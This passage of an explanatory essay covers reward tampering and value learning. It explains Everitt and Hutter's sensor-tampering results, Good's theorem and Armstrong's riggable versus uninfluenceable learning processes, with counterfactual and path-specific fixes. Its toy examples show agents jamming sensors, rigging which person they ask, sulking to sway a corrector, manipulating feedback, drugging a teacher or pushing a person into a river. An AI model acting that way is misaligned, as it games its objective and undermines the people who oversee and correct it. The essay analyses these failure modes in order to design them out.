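The reported reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. The designer doesn't have to list the ways the agent might tamper or locate the agent's beliefs about its sensors inside a neural network. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

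One drawback of the restriction is that the two predictions have to agree exactly whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to arrange this in general. With finitely many utility functions, a designer can work out their probabilities from a few states known to be free of tampering, and two such states were enough in the simulation.

The test must also hold in every state the agent thinks possible. If every action carries a one-in-a-million chance of a sensor fault that breaks the equality, the test allows no action. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action always passes, and ask whether the test could instead be required to hold only on average.

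The agent is still allowed to tamper with the sensor in some cases. Both functions predict 0 in the neutral position, so the agent may jam the sensor at 0 there. If the two functions had equal probabilities, it could also lose the game with a sensor that swaps +1 and −1. This is the chess equivalent of rewiring people to give the opposite answer. The agent has no incentive to do either, and Everitt and Hutter expect tampering to usually take effort, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

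Finally, their results cover only one action followed by one reward. The evidence arrives after the agent's only decision, so we can't tell from the model whether the agent would try to learn. One might program the reduced score directly and drop the test, but an agent with fixed probabilities would never learn over a longer run. If it updated the probabilities at each step and planned using the current ones, it would resist learning for the same reason as the naive Cake or Death agent, and might even delete its ability to learn.

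### Why free information normally can't hurt

Avoiding a free answer seems to conflict with a well-known theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967: someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

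*Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. Suppose, with invented stakes, that a bet on the next toss wins 1 on heads and loses 4 on tails. The chance of heads is 0.75, so the bet is worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and the agent declines. Someone then offers to reveal the previous toss. If it was tails, the coin is fair and the agent still declines. If it was heads, which has a probability of 0.75, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 5/6 and the bet is worth 5/6 − 4/6 = 1/6. Seeing the previous toss is therefore worth 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125.

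To prove the theorem, write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible answers and EU(A | E_k) for the expected utility of act A given answer E_k. An agent that chooses now gets

max_A Σ_k P(E_k) EU(A | E_k),

because it has to pick one act for all the answers. An agent that waits gets

Σ_k P(E_k) max_A EU(A | E_k),

because it can pick a different act for each. It could always pick the same act every time, so waiting can't be worse. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that the agent isn't certain of. The result does not carry over to all agents, however. According to *Can free evidence be bad*, it fails under plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, which is a concern for designs that leave some options unranked.

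*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* states an assumption in the proof, that an act has the same value in a given state of the world whatever the answer turns out to be. The coin example meets this assumption because learning the result of an old toss doesn't change what the bet pays. Cake or Death violates it because asking changes the standard the agent uses to score the result. The programmer favours cake throughout, yet three deaths score 1.5 if the agent hasn't asked and 0 if it has.

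### When learning about values is worth it

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that reflect on their values. The agent starts with broadly described acts and can split one into more specific versions. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange. Sharing it looks no better than fighting until they realise that one mainly wants the seeds and the other wants the rind.

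Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values an evening of volunteering at 5 and could first think about two ways of spending it. They expect to conclude, with equal probability, either that the two ways are worth 8 and 4 or that they are worth 5 and 3. If they were equally likely to end up doing either one, the evening would be worth an average of 6 under the first conclusion and 4 under the second, which average to the original 5. But they can choose the better one after thinking, so they expect (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5.

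The theorem gives a strictly positive gain under four conditions:

- The agent's present value for an act equals the value it expects to give that act after reflection. London and Mohseni call this the *Refinement Reflection Principle*.
- The agent is genuinely uncertain how reflection will turn out.
- Deciding to reflect is not itself evidence about anything the agent already has beliefs about.
- Reflection is free. If it has a cost, the agent should continue only while the expected gain covers it.

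The theorem concerns more specific versions of an act, not rival utility functions, but the reflection principle gives a similar result for Cake or Death. Write U₀(A) for an act's value now and U₁(A) for its value after the answer. If U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)] for every act, then

E[max_A U₁(A)] ≥ max_A E[U₁(A)] = max_A U₀(A),

so asking can't hurt. When the two answers are equally likely, the agent meets this requirement. The cake is worth 0.5 now and either 1 or 0 later, while three deaths are worth 1.5 now and either 0 or 3 later. Asking is worth 2, a gain of 0.5.

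The naive agent has the same present and future values, so it satisfies the principle too. Its mistake is to score its actions after the answer with U₀, where the theorem uses U₁.

The sophisticated agent violates the principle because it values three deaths at 1.5 now and knows it will value them at 0 after asking. It also violates the third condition, because deciding to ask predictably raises the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 1. Asking leads to a loss because the agent's present values differ from the values it expects to have afterward. The agent is also certain of the answer, but that alone would only reduce the gain from asking to zero.

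The principle applies to the value of acts as well as to the probabilities of utility functions, so it also covers the mixed case, which the original conservation condition does not. The value of the plan "make whichever is easy" falls from 1.5 to 0 when the agent hears that the moral option is the hard one.

London and Mohseni treat the reflection principle as a requirement of rationality for an agent thinking about its own values. A value learner satisfies the principle only if the designer's learning process ensures that it holds for every question the agent could ask and every person it could ask.

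## Learning processes the agent cannot bias and learning processes it cannot influence

An agent that chooses whom to ask may be choosing the answer. Armstrong and colleagues study this using the example of a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will ask one parent and treat the reply as final. Banker is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child scores 10 if "banker" is the right goal and 1 if "doctor" is.

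Whether the child is learning anything depends on what it already believes about its parents. If it knows that they agree, it can ask either one and learn an answer that its choice could not have changed. If it knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and a child that prefers banking will ask its mother. A child might also think that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. It then can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but its choice can still change which answer it gets.

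Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process *uninfluenceable* when the parents agree, *riggable* when the parents are known to disagree, and *unriggable* but influenceable when the parents' answers are independent.

### The definitions

Here, a *reward function* R is a utility function over complete histories. The agent doesn't know which *environment* μ produces its observations, but it has a *prior* ξ that assigns a probability to each possible environment before the agent observes anything. The *learning process* ρ can be any rule that gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability of each reward function given a complete history h.

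For the child, a complete history is one question and one answer. In the history MB, the child asks its mother and hears "banker". The other three histories are MD, FB and FD. There are four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, each named by the mother's answer and then the father's. The learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker function R_B after MB or FB, and to the doctor function R_D after MD or FD.

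To define rigging, Armstrong and colleagues average the candidate reward functions, using their probabilities as weights:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

This average is itself a reward function. The post *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* explains why it makes sense to treat probabilities as weights. An agent that will learn nothing more about its goal acts the same whether it gives each of two reward functions a probability of one half or is certain that its goal is half of one plus half of the other.

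A learning process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, from every partial history h_m, the sum

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. In words, nothing the agent does can shift the reward function it expects to end up with.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, P(R | η, μ), such that for every history

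P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The agent then uses its history only to work out which environment it is in, and the environment determines which reward function is correct. When the parents agree, η assigns R_B to the environment BB and R_D to DD.

| The child's belief | Expected function if it asks its mother | Expected function if it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
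| Parents agree: BB or DD, ½ each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Answers independent: ¼ for each environment | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Parents differ: BD for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

No rule η works for the independent parents. Suppose the child asks its mother and hears "banker". BB and BD are now equally likely, but the learning process gives R_B probability 1, so η must assign R_B to BD. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and R_D has probability 1, so η must assign R_D to BD. η can't assign both reward functions to BD. When the parents disagree, the environment contains no fact about the right career that the child could discover by asking.

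The child follows the same rule in all three rows, and only its beliefs differ. A designer therefore can't tell from the rule alone whether a learning process is riggable.

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives an example in which the fault is easier to overlook. A bot guards the private sections of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. It checks for that right by asking for a password. The bot gains by giving users the password while nominally asking for it, so it determines the result of a check that was supposed to reveal a fact about the user.

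### Why an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable

Suppose that ρ is uninfluenceable and the agent has reached the partial history h_m. If it follows policy π from there, the average probability it will give to a reward function R is

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) P(R | h, ρ)

= Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_m, ξ).

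The second line substitutes the definition of uninfluenceable, and the third changes the order of the sums. The last step uses the principle that prevents the agent from biasing its factual learning, which is that the average of its future probabilities for μ equals its present one. The result no longer contains the policy π. Since this holds for every R, the expected reward function can't depend on the policy either.

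Unriggability is close to Armstrong's earlier condition, conservation of expected ethics, applied at every point in the history. A practical benefit is that the expected reward function has a definite value at each stage, whatever the agent does next. According to *Reward function learning*, an agent with an unrestricted learning process has to use the whole episode to assess any one action. This rules out common training methods such as Q-learning, which revise their estimates after every step.

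### The partial converse

An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, as the independent parents show. But Armstrong and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that for any unriggable process there is another process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly larger set of environments, such that:

- ξ′ gives the same probability as ξ to every next observation
- the expected reward function e(h) is the same after every complete history
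- ρ′ is uninfluenceable.

Every policy has the same expected score under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now two equally likely environments, one for each opinion. The four histories have the same probabilities as they did with independent parents, but the right career is now a fact the child can't change.

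The paper's own construction keeps the four original environments and changes the reward functions:

| Environment | Reward function |
|---|---|
| BB | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| DD | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |
| BD and DB | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |

After MB, the environments BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is R_B, as required. The averages for the other histories are also correct. But if the child is in BB, its supposed goal includes doing badly as a doctor, which neither parent wants. Theorem 4 guarantees only that the averages match, so the goal in any single environment can be one that nobody would endorse.

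New information can also easily make an unriggable but influenceable process riggable. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB, so the child's process is unriggable only if BD and DB are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* considers a case where the child finds a parent's diary before asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diary makes the mother 80% likely to say "banker" and reveals nothing about the father. BD then has probability 0.4 and DB 0.1. Asking the mother is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child asks its mother. A diary belonging to the ghost would change both parents' expected answers equally.

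The definition covers every partial history, so a process that allows such a discovery was riggable from the start. An agent that spends time around people will usually learn more about some of them than others before it asks its questions. To be unriggable despite this, a process needs an underlying fact that keeps the answers consistent with each other, and such a fact makes the process uninfluenceable.

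### A chess player that would rather lose

Unriggability, like conservation of expected ethics, constrains only an average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function is R_W, which is 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function is 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, but the coin still decides which side it plays.

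Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the learning process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent always has the goal of losing. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99% of them when it tries to lose. Leaving its goals alone is worth 0.5 and swapping them is worth 0.99, so it swaps them.

Considering heads and tails separately reveals the manipulation. Given heads, swapping cuts the probability of R_W from 1 to 0, and given tails, it raises it from 0 to 1, so the changes cancel in the average. In a comment under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with statistics. A drug that raises blood pressure in half the patients and lowers it by the same amount in the rest has no average effect, although it affects everyone who takes it. An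 unriggable process rules out an average effect of the agent's actions on its goal, while an uninfluenceable one also rules out an effect in each individual case. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* similarly describes uninfluenceable as unriggable "in all background info about the universe".

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter (2020). Sandra has to learn a project's deadline from her teacher, Trisha. She can arrange for easy projects to get early deadlines and hard projects to get late ones without changing the overall share of early deadlines. The delivery drone did much the same when it worded its messages to get "home" on dry days and "work" on flooded ones.

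Shah thinks Sandra's scheme would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on how one formalises the definition. That depends on which environments the prior includes. Suppose each environment specifies how hard the project is and what Trisha would say if Sandra asked her plainly. For an easy project with a late deadline, asking plainly would make "late" right and using the scheme would make "early" right, so the process is influenceable. Theorem 4 implies that a different set of environments would make it uninfluenceable without changing Sandra's behaviour.

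The chess player shows how strange those environments can be. The agent might have a coin that lands heads if it leaves its goals alone and tails if it swaps them, so that its goal is a win for white either way. A second coin does the reverse, so that the goal is always a win for black. If the agent believes it is equally likely to have either coin, it gives heads a probability of one half whatever it does, just as it would with an ordinary coin. Its learning process is then uninfluenceable, because it is only finding out which coin it has. The agent still swaps its goals, because it then plays the side it wants to lose.

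No real coin depends on a later player's choice of goals. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, acknowledges that the equivalence may need "impossible" environments. A designer who wants uninfluenceability to exclude this kind of behaviour therefore has to check that the agent's prior contains only plausible environments.

### Acting against every candidate at once

A riggable process can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent is considering. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces its reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

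| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function the child ends with | Score the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | **9** |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Both functions give a higher reward for asking the father than for asking the mother, 10 against 9 under one and 1 against 0 under the other. But the child scores each action by the function it will hold afterwards, so it compares 9 for asking its mother with 1 for asking its father, and asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. A policy does this if every result it might produce is worse than every possible result of some other policy, according to all the reward functions the agent could learn.

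An agent that maximises its expected score under an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is worse than another by every candidate goal (Proposition 6). Its average goal is the same under both policies, so a policy that is worse by every candidate is also worse by the average. For example, if the parents' answers are independent, asking the mother is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child asks its father.

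Theorem 7 concerns relabelling, in which a designer replaces the candidate reward functions with others but keeps the rule for which evidence supports which candidate. The replacement must preserve weighted averages. A learning process is riggable if and only if some such relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Adding the mother's fee is a relabelling of this kind, because neither reward function in the original version distinguished between the parents.

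For the proof, suppose a process is riggable. Then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Relabel them as follows:

| | Score for a | Score for a′ |
|---|---|---|
| New R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| New R₂ | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a′ also scores 1 more than a under every other candidate, and all remaining actions score 0. Taking a leads to R₁ and scores 1, while taking a′ leads to R₂ and scores 0. The agent therefore takes a, even though a′ scores higher than a under every candidate. Conversely, an unriggable process stays unriggable under any such relabelling, so Proposition 6 rules out this sacrifice.

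Whether a riggable agent behaves this badly depends on its actual reward functions. The child in the original example, for instance, sacrifices nothing. But a designer can't rely on a riggable process to prevent a sacrifice if the candidate reward functions change.

In a comment under *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah describes a case that would worry a designer more. The designer has ensured that every candidate reward function gives more reward for asking a person before doing something than for doing it without asking. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it does so without asking, it will see a look of ecstasy and adopt a function that gives 5 for acting and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a function that gives −1 for acting and 1 for asking. Asking is better by 2 points under both functions, but the agent scores each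 action by the function it would adopt after taking that action. It therefore compares 5 for acting with 1 for asking, and gives the person heroin.

### Faithful to whatever the designer wrote

An uninfluenceable process learns a fact, but the definition doesn't require it to be the right one. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI could immediately ask a guard at random, or it could first find out which guard is truthful and ask that one. In both cases, it accepts the answer.

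The AI can manipulate the more careful procedure. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", while "death" would be easier to satisfy. It can avoid ever becoming certain, so that it never has to accept an answer, or it can use the delay to take control of the guard. The random question prevents both and is a valid learning process. The AI learns that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and they prefer death. It serves cake in both cases because the designer told it to take the answer at face value.

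The post argues that observations can't determine what people prefer unless the designer supplies a rule for inferring preferences from observations. The formal tests check whether the resulting learning process tracks some fact about the world, but the designer chooses which fact.

A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* makes a longer criticism. Suppose the reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every history. The process is uninfluenceable, because η can assign the same function to every environment. The agent still has a strong reason to inject its teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter would still like an agent's learning process to be uninfluenceable, but concludes that this mathematical approach most likely won't work unless further constraints prevent the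 agent from gaining reward through the teacher's state of mind.

The example doesn't undermine the theorems, because the agent's goal was fixed from the start, so the agent is not tampering with evidence about it. But the objection matters for value learning, where a learned reward function may well refer to people's approval or contentment. An agent that has learned such a function without any manipulation can still manipulate people to satisfy it.

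The commenter also suspects that if an agent's real goal can be influenced but its prior rules this out, the agent must be making odd assumptions about the world, which could lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. The commenter couldn't construct a clear toy example, though the chess player that believes its own choices affect a coin comes close. On this view, designers should first look for ways to constrain the agent's actual environment, and turn to its prior only if they find none.

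Shah blames how designers build the agent. They train it to score well under a fixed update rule but never train the rule itself, so the agent learns to exploit it. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are firmer and easier to grip, so the robot throws the bananas away, watches Alice eat an apple and serves her more apples. Alice has a definite preference between the fruits, and the error lies entirely in the rule. Shah suggests assistance games, which make choosing how to gather information part of the agent's task, though he grants that they can go wrong if the prior or the update rule is mistaken. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that assistance games still need the same assumptions connecting behaviour to preferences.

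### Correcting the process while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to specify much of it rigorously in advance. Even a rule as simple as asking a parent requires precise definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave to other work.

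The parents example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the parents agree, with each answer equally likely, so that the child's learning process is uninfluenceable. The designer worries that the parents may be wrong and lets an aunt overrule them. She never objects to "banker", but she changes "doctor" to "banker" 10% of the time, or 50% of the time if the child sulks (these numbers are invented). Sulking raises the expected weight on R_B from 0.55 to 0.75 and the child's expected score from 5.95 to 7.75. The child therefore sulks, and the learning process has become riggable because the aunt can correct the parents.

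The designer could treat the aunt's decision as evidence and specify in advance how much to discount it after a sulk. If the rule is right, the process is uninfluenceable again. But the aunt can no longer correct a mistake in that rule, even though the designer involved her to correct unforeseen mistakes. Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button to correct the same kind of mistake. The process could also remain unriggable if nothing the child did affected the aunt, but then she could not respond to the child's behaviour.

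Armstrong and colleagues describe an algebraic repair that works on any riggable process. The designer picks a default policy. Whenever an action would change the expected reward function relative to that default, the repair cancels the change by adding a correction to the agent's eventual reward function. This resembles utility indifference, except that the correction is a function instead of a number. If the default is not to sulk, the correction for sulking is 0.2R_D − 0.2R_B. The expected function is then 0.55R_B + 0.45R_D whether or not the child sulks, so the child gains nothing by sulking.

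The repair can create bad incentives that don't show up in the averages. A child who sulks and still hears "doctor" ends up with 1.2R_D − 0.2R_B, so it has a reason to do badly as a banker. The repair also guarantees only unriggability, so the child could still steer the aunt's decisions towards the cases where they help it most, as long as the average stayed the same.

Another approach, described by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assumes that the agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. The agent selects two actions independently, takes one, and asks a person for approval of the other, so that tampering doesn't systematically earn approval for itself. They show that this gives the agent the right incentives under a particular class of feedback corruption, both during training and at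 convergence, and that the method scales to complex 3D simulations. It permits continual human feedback, but the guarantee holds only if the corruption belongs to that class.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by having it learn from the evidence that a fixed default policy would have produced. They leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" while being easier to specify and to modify at run time.

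## Learning from what would have been observed without the agent

To show how an agent could learn from what would have happened under a default policy, Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions that a designer could give a new agent:

- maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago
- maximise the reward function that somebody will write in this envelope within the next hour
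- maximise the reward function that somebody would have written in this envelope within the next hour if nobody had switched you on.

If the message in the envelope was written an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The process is riggable if the message has not been written yet, because the agent can write it itself. It becomes uninfluenceable again if the agent must learn what would have been written had nobody switched it on. The agent can still write a message, but doing so gives it no information about what somebody else would have written.

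### Averaging over a default policy

The same method works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π₀. For each environment μ, the agent works out which histories the default policy would produce and what the original process would learn from them:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's own policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the right reward function depends only on the environment, as the definition of uninfluenceable requires. The agent uses its real history only to judge which environment it is in.

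Suppose the delivery drone's default policy is to ask "Where are you?". An OK to the leading message doesn't show how the customer would have answered that question, so the drone gains nothing by sending the leading message. It asks honestly instead and scores 0.6. If the drone can see without a penalty whether the customer's car is at home, and the car reliably shows what the customer would have said, it doesn't need to ask. It then avoids the 0.1 penalty for sending a message and scores 0.7.

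The method also stops the chess player from swapping its goals, provided the default is not to swap them. If the coin lands heads, the agent's goal under the default would have been a win for white, and a swap doesn't change that. But each environment has to specify how the coin lands. If the agent treats the toss as a random event within a single environment, the formula averages R_W and 1 − R_W. The average is 0.5 however the game ends, so the agent has no reason to play well.

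### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 3 grid. The agent starts one square from its father and two squares from its mother, with money directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions, including the step onto the money or the stethoscope. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then it weights the two functions equally. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say. They trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each setting.

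| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Answers independent | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
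| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the ordinary agent makes an unnecessary trip because its learning process counts only answers it has heard. In the second, it avoids hearing "doctor" for the same reason that the sophisticated Cake or Death agent avoids hearing "cake". The agent values taking the money without asking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the true reward is −0.1.

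When the answers are independent, the ordinary agent prefers the father because he is nearer, and expects to earn 5.2. But the father contradicts the mother half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong item and earns −0.3. The average over the four combinations of answers is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45.

These results illustrate the definitions but are weak evidence that the method would work in practice. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. If they had chosen the father's answer instead, asking him would have been right in the third setting and the ordinary agent would have earned its 5.2. They also gave the agents accurate beliefs about the parents, so neither agent had to infer from someone's behaviour what that person would have said.

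### Cutting the path from action to evidence

A *causal influence diagram* shows what the counterfactual method removes. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), each diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, its utility and everything else that matters, with arrows representing causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, in diagrams with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the utility. Such a chain makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it.

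The main chains for the two kinds of learner are:

```
Ordinary learner
  action → what people say → reward function → reward
  action → state of the world → reward

Counterfactual learner
  default policy → what people would have said → reward function → reward
  action → state of the world → reward
  action → what people say → later action → state of the world → reward
```

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) diagrams the counterfactual learner with two copies of most nodes, one for actual events and one for events under a fixed safe policy. The two copies share a node for the user's real preferences, so what people actually say is evidence of what they would have said under the safe policy. But their actual remarks can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has no reason to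 influence those remarks except to make them more informative about what people would have said under the safe policy.

This result depends on three assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, because the agent may then want to change it to look cooperative.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works.
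- The reward depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent will have later.

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a user wants an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, while stepping on certain tiles changes the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it predicts that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

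The remaining incentive to gather information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences faster. Similarly, the drone might read a customer's private messages to predict the reply to its question.

An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), compares this design with two others. It considers an agent that knows people object to stealing but hasn't yet received any feedback about theft. If the agent scores plans using only the feedback it has received so far, it steals until someone corrects it. If it uses the feedback it expects to receive, it may refrain from stealing, but it has an incentive to manipulate that feedback. A counterfactual agent uses the feedback it would expect under the default policy, so it has no incentive to manipulate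 feedback, and it refrains from stealing as long as the feedback under that policy would have revealed the objection to theft.

### Path-specific objectives

The same method can protect things other than evidence about values. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. They write Z for the delicate part and S for the rest. Their agent scores an action a by the utility it would get if a had its usual effects on S while Z developed as it would have under a default action. The agent therefore gets no credit for what it achieves by changing Z.

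The designer can estimate how Z would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or assuming Z stays at its present value. The counterfactual learner is a special case in which Z is the reward function.

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent values the short path as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path and earns 1. However, the test makes it act at random 10% of the time. If it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path.

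The path-specific agent takes advantage of the accident because it restarts the comparison from the current state at every step. The envelope agent always compares with a world in which nobody switched it on. Suppose a household robot accidentally changes its owner's taste in music. A path-specific robot whose delicate state is the owner's taste would play what the owner likes now, while an envelope robot would play what the owner would have liked if the robot had never been switched on. Restarting the comparison lets the robot respond to real changes in people, but also makes it accept changes it has already caused.

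Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. In 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. None of them stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. *Agent Incentives* likewise notes that an agent may have no incentive to control something even if every optimal policy affects it as a side effect.

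The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Stability would fail if, for example, the articles that interest a user most also happened to radicalise them. A single bad case like this can disprove stability, but they regard proving it as an open problem. Deciding which parts of the world are delicate is also partly an ethical choice.

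### Who picks the default policy

If a child's mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the counterfactual method stops the child from choosing its own career by picking which parent to ask. But the designer makes that choice instead, by deciding which parent the default policy would ask. Either default is uninfluenceable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

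A default policy of doing nothing may produce very little evidence, though it seems more neutral. People rarely give instructions to a household robot that is switched off, for example. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default that seeks knowledge or acts at random, so that the imagined history covers a wider range of situations. The agent never has to carry out the default policy, but the choice of policy still matters, because if the policy pressed people for answers, the agent would learn from what they would have said under pressure.

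### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Even with a good default, the agent has to predict the evidence that default would have produced. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to do this if the causes of the reward function are stable, learnable and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Unlike with other designs, nobody has to specify in advance how people's remarks relate to their true values, because the agent can simulate the old learning process, whatever its flaws. The simulation can take a lot of computation, since the agent may have to repeat it at every step.

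Experiments often can't determine what someone would have said to a different question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone randomly sends each customer either the honest question or the leading one. Half of those asked the honest question reply "work". Of those asked the leading one, 80% reply OK and 20% object. If all the objectors would have said "work" to the honest question, then 37.5% of the customers who replied OK would have too (30 out of 80). If none of the objectors would have, the figure is 62.5% (50 out of 80). More trials of this kind can't distinguish the two cases, because the drone never gets a customer's reply to both questions in the same circumstances.

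Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. When their agent plans more than one step ahead, experiments can't identify the effects it needs. A designer can calculate these effects in a simulation, but outside one must make further assumptions or use approximations.

The diagram can also be wrong. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing its users. The model must predict whether the original user, unaffected by earlier recommendations, would click. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers commonly fit such models to past user data. If users had reacted differently to recommendations, the model would have learned to predict different clicks. So the way people respond to influence shapes the agent's objective, but the simple diagram has no arrow for this.

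*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats counterfactual decision-making as a form of learning separate from ordinary experiments. Randomising an agent's actions normally removes its natural inclinations, whereas *counterfactual randomisation* takes them into account and allows a wider range of policies. It also studies how a learner can imitate an expert when the reward is not well specified and hidden factors may affect both the expert's actions and their outcomes. The learner has observations of the expert and a causal diagram. One example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a human driver. Such methods may improve a value learner's predictions, but someone still has to supply a correct diagram and choose the default policy.

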